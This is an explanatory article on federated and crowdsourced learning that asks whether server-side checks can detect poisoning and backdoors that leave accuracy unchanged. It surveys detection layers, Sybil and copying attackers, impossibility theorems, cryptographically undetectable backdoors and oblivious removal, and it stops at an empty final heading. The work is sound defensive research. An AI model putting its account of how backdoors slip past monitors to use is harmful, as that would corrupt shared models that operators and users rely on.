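# Can detection layers in federated and crowdsourced learning catch poisoning that leaves performance metrics unchanged?

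## How shared training works and what each detection layer checks

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner (a phone, a hospital, a factory gateway) trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back the changed copy, and a central server combines the copies into the next version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the averaging procedure that most later work builds on. The team worked at Google and wanted to use phone data that was too private to collect to predict the next word a person would type or which photos they would look at again. Crowdsourced learning opens this process, or the labelling of training examples, to outside workers whom a platform recruits and usually pays. In both settings, a worker is a participant who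 trains on its own data or supplies labels for the shared model. Many papers say "client" instead.

Leaving the data with its owners protects privacy, but it also prevents the most direct check on quality, because nobody at the server can inspect a worker's dataset for false labels. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the shared model through false data, labels or updates, and a platform has to infer it from indirect signs. The platform normally tracks the main-task metrics, which are accuracy and loss (how far the model's predictions are from the right answers) on ordinary test data. It may also compute statistics on what each worker sends, such as its size and direction. Poisoning is hard to detect when all of these measurements look normal for the worker responsible.

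### One round of training

Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*, describe a round in four steps:

1. The server selects a subset of the workers, often at random.
2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each selected worker trains the model on its own data, usually for a few passes.
4. The workers return their models, and the server averages them into the next shared model.

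In their experiments the server drew five of 50 simulated workers each time and repeated the cycle for 100 rounds. The change a worker makes to the model's parameters between receiving it and returning it is that worker's update, and the combining in step 4 is aggregation. The standard rule is a weighted average:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \dots + n_m w_m}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

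Here $m$ is the number of workers selected for the round, $n_1$ is the number of training examples the first worker holds, $w_1$ is the list of parameters it returns, and so on up to worker $m$. The new shared model is $w_{\text{new}}$. The formula weights each worker's parameters in proportion to its number of training examples.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three workers take part.

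| Worker | Examples | Weight | Returned value | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.01, so the new value is 0.51. In a real model, the server repeats this sum for every parameter, and one of the digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 of them. The result shows little about the individual updates. For example, 0.51 doesn't show that A and B pushed the value in opposite directions. The server also has to trust the example counts used to set the weights, because it never receives the examples themselves.

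McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks gives a working network. They used pairs of digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network. In every round of federated learning, all selected workers likewise start from the same shared model.

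McMahan and colleagues noted that in the original design, updates can be aggregated without knowing their source, so workers could send them without identifying information. Their study also excluded workers who send corrupted updates. The design left little room for policing workers, because most detection layers (checks made at any stage from admitting workers to releasing the model) need to link each update to its sender.

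### Why honest workers look different from one another

Data heterogeneity, also called non-IID data, means that honest workers hold differently distributed data, so their updates differ. This is normal because, for example, the data on a phone reflects its owner's habits. In *VARS-FL*, Lakas and Ferrag (2026) simulated 100 devices learning to recognise network attacks and deliberately spread the data unevenly. Each device held between 426 and 5,152 examples, covering anywhere from one traffic class to all fifteen. An honest device that has seen only one kind of attack will send an update unlike most others.

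Heterogeneity also makes the shared model worse and its progress less steady. When Taiwo and colleagues gave every worker the same mix of malware families, accuracy on one dataset reached 99.0% and the learning curve was smooth. Final accuracy fell to 83.9% at a moderately high level of skew and 47.6% at the most extreme level. Accuracy also fluctuated between rounds as the skew grew, because each round's handful of workers pulled the model towards the classes they held. None of these runs included an attacker, so a platform that treats a sudden dip in accuracy or an odd-looking update as a sign of poisoning will raise many false alarms.

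### What a crowdsourced platform adds

Members of a closed federation, such as a group of hospitals, know one another, whereas a crowdsourced platform lets strangers join and leave. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) describe a typical crowdsourced workflow in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*. A task publisher specifies the model, the validation data and the pay, and places the payment in escrow. Workers apply, and the platform selects among them by eligibility and reputation, a score based on past behaviour. It may also require collateral. The selected workers train the model and submit updates, which an evaluator filters and aggregates. When the task ends, the platform revises each worker's reputation, which affects their chances of being selected for the next one.

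Pay attracts free-riders, who don't intend to corrupt anything but send stale or low-effort updates to collect the reward. The checks have to deal with them as well as with attackers. Reputation gives honest workers a reason to be careful, but an attacker who passes the checks also gains reputation, which makes them more likely to be selected later.

Some platforms ask people for labels instead of updates. Each person names the category of a picture or message, and the operator trains the model on the answers. Because the operator holds the items, it can give the same one to several people and compare their answers, which it can't do when each worker's data stays private.

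### Kinds of poisoning, and which of them accuracy can show

Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse in general. *FAROS* (2026), a paper on backdoor defence, lists its typical aims as stopping training from converging and lowering overall performance. A successful attack of this kind must show in the main-task metrics, because it is meant to lower them. The platform may still not know whether an attack caused the drop or who was responsible.

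A narrower attack tries to cause errors in only one class or group. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 50 workers and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some workers trained on data in which dogs were labeled "cat". With 40% of the workers malicious, the model's recall for dogs (the share of dog pictures it classified correctly) fell by 69.2 points to 0%, while overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test pictures, so their lost recall alone should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The other nine classes must have gained enough to make up the difference, which hid part of the damage from anyone watching the overall figure. With 10% of workers malicious, dog recall fell by 7.9 points, which alone would lower overall accuracy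 by 0.8 points.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, while the model handles other inputs normally. Ordinary test data does not contain the feature, so both overall and per-class accuracy on that data can stay unchanged. Researchers measure backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the feature on which the model does what the attacker wants. They can compute this rate because they planted the backdoor and know the feature, but a platform operator does not know the feature and so cannot compute it.

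Papers use "targeted" for different kinds of attack. Tolpegin and colleagues use it for their attack on one class, while *FAROS* counts backdoors as the leading example, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether per-class accuracy would reveal the damage.

How the corruption enters also matters. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates data poisoning, which alters what a worker trains on, from model poisoning, which alters the training process or the update directly. A worker with poisoned data may still run the training program exactly as prescribed. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against false labels, notes that such workers can produce updates of ordinary size, which a limit on update size will let through.

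### A class that disappears inside the noise

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items and one class makes up 2% of them, or 200 items. The model correctly classifies 95% of that class (190 items) and 90% of the other 9,800 (8,820 items), so its overall accuracy is 90.1%. If an attack makes the model misclassify all 200 items in the small class and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls to 88.2%, a drop of 1.9 percentage points. In general, the overall drop equals the class's share of the test set times the drop in accuracy on that class, here 0.02 × 95.

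Whether an operator would notice the 1.9-point drop depends on how much accuracy varies without an attack. *FedDisco* (2023), which proposes a way to weight workers with skewed data, reports this variation on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, none of them malicious and ten sampled in each round. Under plain weighted averaging, accuracy over the last ten rounds had a mean of 54.27% and a standard deviation of 3.44 points. The drop is a little over half of that standard deviation, so an operator comparing one round with the next would not pick it out. With *FedDisco*'s weighting, the standard deviation fell to 1.84 points. In the steadiest combination tested it was 0.76 points, so a 1.9-point drop would stand out.

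Averaging accuracy over several rounds also helps, and researchers already do it for other reasons. *FedAdaVR* (2026), which tests training with only five workers per round, reports accuracy averaged over the final rounds. If the noise were independent between rounds and had the spread measured under plain averaging, an operator would need about 26 rounds before the attack and 26 after it for a 1.9-point difference to reach two standard errors. But real rounds are not independent, and the model keeps improving while the operator collects them. If the attacker was present from the first round, the operator has no attack-free rounds to compare with.

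Measuring accuracy per class makes the poisoning in the example easy to detect, because accuracy on the 200 items falls from 95% to 0%. To do this, the operator needs to know which classes or groups matter and have enough labelled examples of each. In the network data that Lakas and Ferrag used, the rarest of the fifteen classes makes up 0.1% of examples, so losing it entirely would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. They therefore use macro-F1 as their main measure. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores with equal weight for each class. If one class's score falls from perfect to zero, macro-F1 falls by 6.7 points.

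A low score on a rare class is weak evidence of an attack, though, because models often handle rare classes poorly even without one. In the best runs, which had only honest workers, accuracy averaged 81.9% but macro-F1 averaged 64.2%, because the model did poorly on some classes.

### The layers in the order a worker meets them

1. Admission: the platform examines an applicant's account, device credentials or deposit, and assumes that one party cannot cheaply pass as many.
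2. Selection by reputation: the platform ranks workers on their record, and assumes both that earlier checks judged that record correctly and that past behaviour predicts the next round.
3. Inspection of updates: the server compares the updates with one another or with a reference and sets aside those that stand out, on the assumption that malicious updates differ from honest ones by more than honest ones differ among themselves.
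4. Performance test: the server runs a worker's model, or the new shared model, on data of its own, and assumes that this data includes the inputs on which the corruption would show.
5. Robust aggregation: the server replaces the plain average with a rule that limits what a minority of bad updates can do, such as a median, and assumes that honest workers are the majority and broadly agree.
6. Removal: the operator changes the aggregated model, for instance by fine-tuning it on clean data, to erase a backdoor without finding who planted it, and assumes that clean data is at hand and that the backdoor will not survive the treatment.
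7. Cryptographic proof: the server verifies a mathematical proof that a worker carried out the prescribed computation, and assumes that this computation is harmless on whatever data the worker fed into it.

Proof, the last layer, differs most from the others. It can accompany an update at any stage, and it checks a computation rather than the update's content. Bouchiha and Blanc point out that in one published scheme, where workers prove the accuracy of their models, a worker who has put a backdoor into its own training data can still produce a valid proof.

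Several of the assumptions depend on the number of workers, but the server counts accounts. A Sybil is one of several false identities run by the same party. Raj P V and colleagues describe Sybils as a way for a single attacker, or a small group, to gain the influence of many participants. If the admission process lets Sybils in, a small minority of the people involved can submit a majority of the updates in a round, and taking the median of those updates then gives no protection. Secure aggregation creates a different problem because this cryptographic protocol shows the server only the sum of the updates, leaving it no individual updates to inspect or test.

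Detection layers can also rely on the same evidence. In Lakas and Ferrag's system, the server measures how much each worker's returned model lowers the loss on a validation set, then uses that measurement to update a reputation score that decides most of the places in later rounds. The performance test and the reputation-based selection therefore depend on the same measurement. The system is designed to speed up learning from uneven data and assumes honest workers. If a worker sent a backdoored model that lowered the loss on clean data, the worker would do well on the test and gain reputation, which would improve its chances of selection in later rounds. The test also requires the server to have a labelled validation set with the same class proportions as the final test data (110,407 examples in their case), and many federations exist because nobody can assemble such a set.

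### How to score a detection layer

Two rates measure the accuracy of a layer that flags malicious workers. The true positive rate is the share of malicious workers it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest workers it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a layer that flags every worker has a perfect true positive rate.

The proportion of attackers matters as much as either rate. If 20 of 1,000 workers are malicious, a layer with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 19 attackers and 49 honest workers, so more than two thirds of the flagged workers would be honest. On a platform that pays workers, those 49 would lose income or standing. They are also unlikely to be a random sample, because when data differs between workers, the honest workers who stand out tend to be those with unusual data. If they include most of the workers who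 hold examples of a rare class, excluding them can leave the model unable to recognize that class, which is what an attacker targeting the class would have wanted.

Robust aggregation and removal may not identify any attackers, so researchers judge them by the resulting model's main-task metrics and, for backdoor attacks, its attack success rate. A defence can do well on these measures with a mediocre true positive rate if the attackers it misses have too little weight to affect the model much.

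These figures hold only for the attackers tested. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts its behaviour to pass it, for example by keeping its updates within the range that honest workers produce. Rates measured against attackers who ignore the defence are likely to overstate how well it would work on a platform whose checks are public, or whose workers can learn by trial which submissions the platform accepts.

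## What has been proved about detecting poisoning that looks normal

An attacker who keeps every measurement within its normal range may still leave faint evidence, but there are several proven limits on how much a server can do with it. Some are statistical and hold however much computing power the server has, while others come from cryptography and hold only if certain computations are hard.

### How well any test can do

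Suppose a server measures something about each worker's update and flags the worker if the result falls in a certain range. Honest workers produce results with one probability distribution, and malicious workers produce them with another. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. A result in the flagged range is such an event. Its probability is the true positive rate for malicious workers and the false positive rate for honest ones, so:

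$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le \text{total variation distance}$$

This limit applies to every test on that measurement. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical, in which case flagging works no better than chance, and 1 if they never overlap, in which case a perfect test exists. A test that knows both distributions can reach the limit by comparing how probable the observation is under each. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use the same distance to analyse backdoor detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*.

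Suppose a measurement is normally distributed among honest workers with a standard deviation of 1, and malicious workers' results have the same spread but a mean 0.2 higher. The total variation distance is then 0.08. The gap between the shares of malicious and honest workers flagged reaches its maximum of 8 percentage points when the server puts its threshold midway between the two means, where it flags 54% of malicious workers and 46% of honest ones. If the server allows a false positive rate of only 1%, it catches 1.7% of malicious workers in a single round.

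The server can do better by adding up a worker's results over many rounds. After $T$ rounds, the total shift is $0.2T$ and, if the rounds are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{T}$. The shift is therefore $0.2\sqrt{T}$ standard deviations.

| Rounds the worker takes part in | Shift in standard deviations | Malicious workers caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
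| 1 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 95% |

The test counts only the rounds in which a worker takes part. In Taiwo and colleagues' malware experiments, each worker would take part in about ten rounds, so the test would catch 4.5% of such attackers.

The example also assumes that the server knows the direction of the attacker's shift. An update has as many components as the model has parameters, and an attack could shift any combination of them. Suppose the model has 1,663,370 parameters, like the digit recogniser McMahan and colleagues trained, and each component of an update has independent noise with standard deviation 1. A server that doesn't know the direction could instead test the length of the accumulated deviation, but it would need about 181,000 rounds to catch 95% of attackers whose shift has length 0.2.

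Accumulation over rounds also makes the test more likely to flag honest workers with unusual data. If an honest worker's data shift its updates by 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction as the attack, the test will flag that worker 95% of the time after 400 rounds. The 1% false positive rate applies only to honest workers with no such shift.

A server could allow for this by setting its threshold on a realistic population. Suppose each honest worker has a constant offset caused by its data, and these offsets have a standard deviation of 0.2 across workers. A malicious worker adds 0.2 to the offset its own data would give. Averaging over rounds reduces the noise but not the offsets. At a 1% false positive rate, the test now catches 8.8% of malicious workers after 400 rounds, and at most 9.2% however many rounds it runs.

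### Two situations the server cannot tell apart

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a theorem about this difficulty. It studies Byzantine workers, a term from distributed computing for participants who may send anything and may coordinate with one another. An update that looks very different from the rest may come from a malicious worker, in which case the server should ignore it, or from an honest worker with rare data, in which case it contains information that no other worker can supply. The server cannot tell these cases apart from the update alone, because it can be the same in both.

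A small example shows the cost. Twenty workers are training a model with one parameter. The reports of 18 workers favour the value 0, and the reports of the other two favour 1. Consider two possible explanations:

- The two workers favouring 1 are malicious. The honest workers' best value is 0.
- The two workers favouring 1 are honest, and two of those favouring 0 are malicious but behave like ordinary workers. The best value for the 18 honest workers is 2/18, or about 0.11.

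The server receives identical reports under both explanations, so it has to choose the same value for both. That value is at least 0.056 from the right answer under one of them. Further rounds can't reduce this minimum error because they only bring more of the same reports.

The general theorem is about gradients, which list how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so a worker's gradients determine its update. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of workers, and let $\zeta^2$ be an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training method, Karimireddy and colleagues construct a set of workers on which the final error is at least proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training runs.

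They also tested malicious workers who sent exact copies of one honest worker's updates. Every statistic of a copy is normal because an honest worker produced the original, but the copies do damage by overcounting that worker's data. The experiment used handwritten digits and 25 workers, five of them malicious, with different digits concentrated on different workers. Accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median of each parameter, and 37.3% with Krum, a rule that picks the single update closest to its neighbours. When all workers held the same mix of digits, every rule scored between 90% and 94%.

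The robust rules did worse than the plain average because they depend on there being a typical worker, and with divided data there may not be one. If about half the workers report +1 and the rest report −1, the mean is about 0, but the median of an odd number of reports has to be +1 or −1, and a few extra copies on one side decide which. Karimireddy and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the updates in random pairs before applying the rule. This raised the median's accuracy to 78.6% and Krum's to 53.2%, but it didn't identify any of the copying workers. A server could also discard exact duplicates, though their content would not show which sender was honest.

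### How much error is unavoidable

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, replaced $\zeta^2$ with a more realistic description of how honest workers differ. Let $n$ be the number of workers and $b$ the number who are malicious. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of honest worker $i$ and $\bar g$ for the average gradient of all honest workers. Their condition is:

$$\text{average of } \|g_i - \bar g\|^2 \text{ over honest workers} \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2$$

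The left side measures how much honest workers disagree. $G^2$ limits the disagreement at the honest workers' best model, where their average gradient is zero. $B^2$ limits how much the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point.

Earlier bounds set $B$ to zero, which excludes even simple problems. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, two workers fit a straight line with one parameter, $\theta$. One worker's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is 0. The average gradient is $\theta/2$, and the disagreement is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does, so no fixed $G^2$ can bound it. But the disagreement always equals the square of the average gradient, so $G^2 = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$ describe this pair exactly.

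Under this condition, a training method can guarantee a final error of $\varepsilon$ only if both of the following hold:

$$\frac{b}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}\cdot G^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the honest workers' average loss on the final model minus the lowest average loss any model could give them. The number $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The theorem applies to smooth losses with a single minimum.

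The proof also compares two possible sets of honest workers that produce the same reports. In the 20-worker example, if each worker's loss is half the squared distance from its favoured value, then $\mu = 1$ and $B^2 = 0$. When the two unusual workers are honest, $G^2$ is 0.099 and the formula gives a minimum error of 0.0015, which is exactly the extra loss from missing the best value by 0.056.

The table shows how the factor $b/(n-(2+B^2)b)$ grows for 20 workers.

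| Malicious workers | Share | Factor if $B^2=0$ | Factor if $B^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 7 | 35% | 1.17 | no finite guarantee |

With $B^2 = 1$, going from two malicious workers to six multiplies the unavoidable error by 21. A seventh takes the malicious share past the breakdown point of one third, beyond which no method can guarantee any finite error. An honest majority, here 13 of 20 workers, is therefore not enough for robust aggregation when workers' data differ in this way.

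In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the total error into a part that shrinks as training continues and a permanent part caused by malicious workers. They proved lower bounds on the permanent error and on the computation needed to shrink the rest, and designed methods that match those bounds up to logarithmic factors. Their analysis uses the older condition with $B = 0$.

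Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, obtained tight bounds for the more general condition. They describe each aggregation rule by a number $\kappa$, which limits how far its output can stray from the honest average relative to the spread among honest workers. The permanent error is proportional to:

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$. At that value, the expression equals $b/(n-(2+B^2)b)$ times $G^2$, the same dependence that Allouah and colleagues found. The choice of rule can matter a lot. With 20 workers, two of them malicious, and $B^2 = 1$, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 0.125 and the expression equals $0.143\,G^2$. For a rule with a $\kappa$ of 0.5, it equals $G^2$, seven times as much.

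Ruan and colleagues also separated the effect of heterogeneity from the effect of noise, which arises because workers compute each gradient on a small sample of their data. Momentum, in which workers send a running average of their recent gradients, eliminates the permanent error due to noise. The error due to heterogeneity remains, for the same reason that waiting longer did not help the server tell an attacker from honest workers with constant offsets.

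### Why an error bound does not settle who is malicious

These theorems bound the loss of the final model on honest workers' data. They don't give true or false positive rates for detecting malicious workers. A server with a good aggregation rule might keep the error close to the minimum without ever identifying a malicious worker. It might also identify one through evidence the theorems don't cover, such as registration records showing that several accounts belong to the same person. The bounds describe the worst case. Each proof constructs a set of workers that no server could sort correctly, but workers in a real federation may be easier to sort.

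There are two known ways around the bounds. One is to use a model with enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. All honest gradients then reach zero at the same model, so $G^2$ is zero and the unavoidable error vanishes. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the best model in this case if $B^2$ is small enough for the given share of malicious workers. As training proceeds, the honest workers' gradients become more similar, so a worker who keeps pushing the model in a different direction becomes easier to detect.

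The other way is to give the server clean data. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that score workers against such data, because servers often have none. But a server with labelled examples of a rare class could check whether an unusual update improves the model on that class. This might show whether the worker was contributing knowledge of the class or damaging the model.

Neither way rules out a backdoor, because the attacker's chosen feature is normally absent from both the honest workers' data and the server's clean data. A model with enough parameters to fit everyone's data may also be able to learn an extra behaviour on inputs that nobody tests. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors in heterogeneous federations as an open problem and restrict their work to overall accuracy.

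### No detector works against every backdoor

If updates don't reveal an attacker, the operator can still examine the finished model. Pichler and colleagues study a setting in which an attacker replaces a share of the training examples and someone else trains the model in the standard way. The detector receives the model and some clean examples and must decide whether the training data contained a backdoor.

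Their impossibility proof gives the detector even more information. It has access to the entire training set and the exact distribution of clean examples, and lacks only the distribution of the attacker's examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than random guessing. This remains true when the attacker's distribution must be very different from the clean one, as long as the two can overlap slightly.

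Very different distributions can be hard to tell apart. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over an enormous set of possibilities, while the attacker draws only from a secret tenth of that set. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.9, but every example the attacker uses could also appear in clean data. Because the tenth is secret, the main evidence of poisoning is that some examples repeat more often than they would in clean data, and repeats hardly ever occur when the set is large enough.

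Pichler and colleagues calculate how large the training set must be for reliable detection to be possible when the number of possible examples is finite. The minimum size grows roughly with the square root of that number. With an error rate of 10% and distributions at least 0.9 apart, the minimum is about 400 training examples for a table with a million possible records, and more than $10^{943}$ for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

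This is a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning that a method that has to work in every possible case can't do well in all of them. For each detector, there is some backdoor that defeats it, but the theorem doesn't show that any single backdoor defeats every detector. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed when its designers make correct assumptions about the attack. They also observe that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate reported for clean ones.

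The proof makes no assumption about computing power, so the result holds however fast the detection algorithm is. The attacker in the proof resembles a federated worker who poisons its own data and then runs the training program as prescribed. The main difference is that a federated server also knows which updates came from the same worker. The theorem does not cover that information, and poisoned examples concentrated in one worker's dataset may be easier to find than the same examples scattered through a common pool.

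### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the model's size. A difference in test accuracy would easily distinguish the two models, so an undetectable backdoor must leave the main-task metrics looking normal.

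The paper has separate results for two kinds of inspection. Under black-box inspection, the customer can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a firm can add a backdoor to any model that is undetectable under black-box inspection, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and digital signatures depend on them. Without the secret key, the customer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

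The 2022 proofs for white-box inspection, where the customer sees every parameter, cover only two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The firm uses the agreed training data and program and manipulates only the random numbers that the program starts from. A customer who checked the data and the program but not the random numbers would miss the backdoor.

Two later papers extended white-box undetectability to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided that the firm obfuscates the finished network by rewriting its code to make it very hard to understand. The result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of this technique that remains impractical.

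Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved that an attacker can backdoor an ordinary multi-layer image classifier, without obfuscation, so that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish it from a clean model with small random changes added, as the network's layers become very wide. The attacker has full control of the parameters of a model that it publishes for others to download. They used the randomly changed model as the reference because trained models have no known distribution of "normal" parameters. Under certain conditions, the random changes leave all the clean model's classifications the same.

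In the experiments, three existing detectors were right 56% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the model's accuracy on clean inputs fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Someone who downloads the model has no earlier version to compare it with, but a federated server measures accuracy throughout training and might detect the larger drops.

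| Result | What the defender sees | Assumption | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | The model or all its training data, plus clean examples | None about computation | A share of the training data |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | One-way functions exist | The whole finished model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | All parameters and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | The random numbers used in training |
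| Kalavasis and colleagues | All parameters of an obfuscated network | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Training and release |
| Choudhary and colleagues | All parameters | Sparse PCA is hard | All parameters of the finished model |

### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

Nobody has proved any of these computational assumptions, and similar ones were refuted in 2026. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) describes the refutation, which provided a faster algorithm but not a polynomial-time one. The backdoor proofs rely on different problems and need only the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

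Sparse PCA is the problem of distinguishing random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. The evidence that it is hard comes largely from another problem, planted clique, in which someone hides a fully connected group of nodes in a random network. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (September 2026), no polynomial-time algorithm is known for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. As of that paper, the assumption behind the results for multi-layer classifiers had not been refuted.

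The white-box proof for one of the simple networks assumes that it is hard to find short distances in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples* (Hu, 2026) somewhat weakens the case for this assumption by giving a faster algorithm for learning with errors, a closely related problem. The algorithm's running time is still far from polynomial.

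In November 2026, Anthropic reported a much faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined the findings in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack exploits the algebraic structure of special lattices that some encryption standards use. Anthropic found no improvement for unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers other results in the same release evidence for their security. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, so this attack does not undermine it.

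### From a whole model to a share of the updates

A federated worker has much less control over the model than the attackers in the cryptographic proofs, because the server chooses the starting parameters and averages each worker's update with the others. Even if a worker sent a model with a provably undetectable backdoor, the averaging would change its parameters, and none of these theorems guarantees that the backdoor would still work or stay hidden. A worker also has no obvious way to use obfuscation, since the server averages plain parameters.

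A worker who can only poison its data is in an even weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning probably could not meet their definition, because existing statistical methods find traces of it in a model's internal representations. A worker who can send any update it likes has more control than that, but less than full control of the model, and the proofs do not settle this case.

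Repeated participation by a worker could help the server detect poisoning. The sparse PCA assumption covers only signals below a certain strength, and that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. If a worker's updates kept carrying the same hidden direction, a hundred times as many samples would lower the limit to a tenth. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues concerns a single published model, so it does not cover what a server could learn from a long series of updates.

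Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it computes the same outputs but no amount of ordinary gradient training changes it. This would protect a backdoor that a customer's fine-tuning might otherwise disrupt. In a federation, this rewriting would probably attract attention because the shared model would stop improving.

The strongest impossibility results apply to someone who supplies the whole model, such as a vendor whose pre-trained model a platform uses as its starting point. This does not prove that a server can catch a malicious worker.

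### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor can still be removed. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around to zero after a maximum, as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, ask the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then ask it to add the two answers, which cancels $u$. If the three calls fail independently, all three are correct 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to about 1%, without revealing which inputs the program gets wrong.

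The same trick can defeat a backdoor because the model never receives the input the attacker prepared. Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but the attacker has made the model return 100 for an input of 4. The defender can instead give the model 10 and 6. It returns 30 and 18, and the difference is 12, the correct answer for 4. The defender has to choose pairs in which each input looks ordinary by itself. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its answers are probably right, and combining the results from many pairs corrects for occasional errors.

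In this 2024 work, Goldwasser and colleagues count a procedure as successful if, whatever model it is given, it produces essentially the same predictions as a model generated independently of the attacker. They proved that this is possible when the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, where the procedure corrects one prediction at a time. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, it produces an entire clean model. The defender only needs to query the suspect model, and the proofs make no assumption about how the attacker built it.

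This transfers to federated learning more easily than the impossibility results do, because it doesn't matter how many workers were malicious or what they sent. The shared model only has to be accurate on average. But the true labels must have the right mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or medical scans do. The 2024 paper also proves that some assumption about the data is necessary. Some of its procedures also need correctly labelled examples, which a federated server may not have.

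A simpler approach, smoothing, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that this can neutralise backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, if the defender knows roughly how small the changes are and if the true labels vary smoothly. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker who targets a particular input can get around smoothing by corrupting the model's answers for everything near it, which makes the average wrong too. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because those nearby inputs are a tiny part of the data.

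No one has yet proved that any method removes backdoors from the image classifiers used in practice. Operators can fine-tune a suspect model on clean data, but Choudhary and colleagues found that this reduced their backdoor's success only in some configurations.

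## What experiments on single detection layers found

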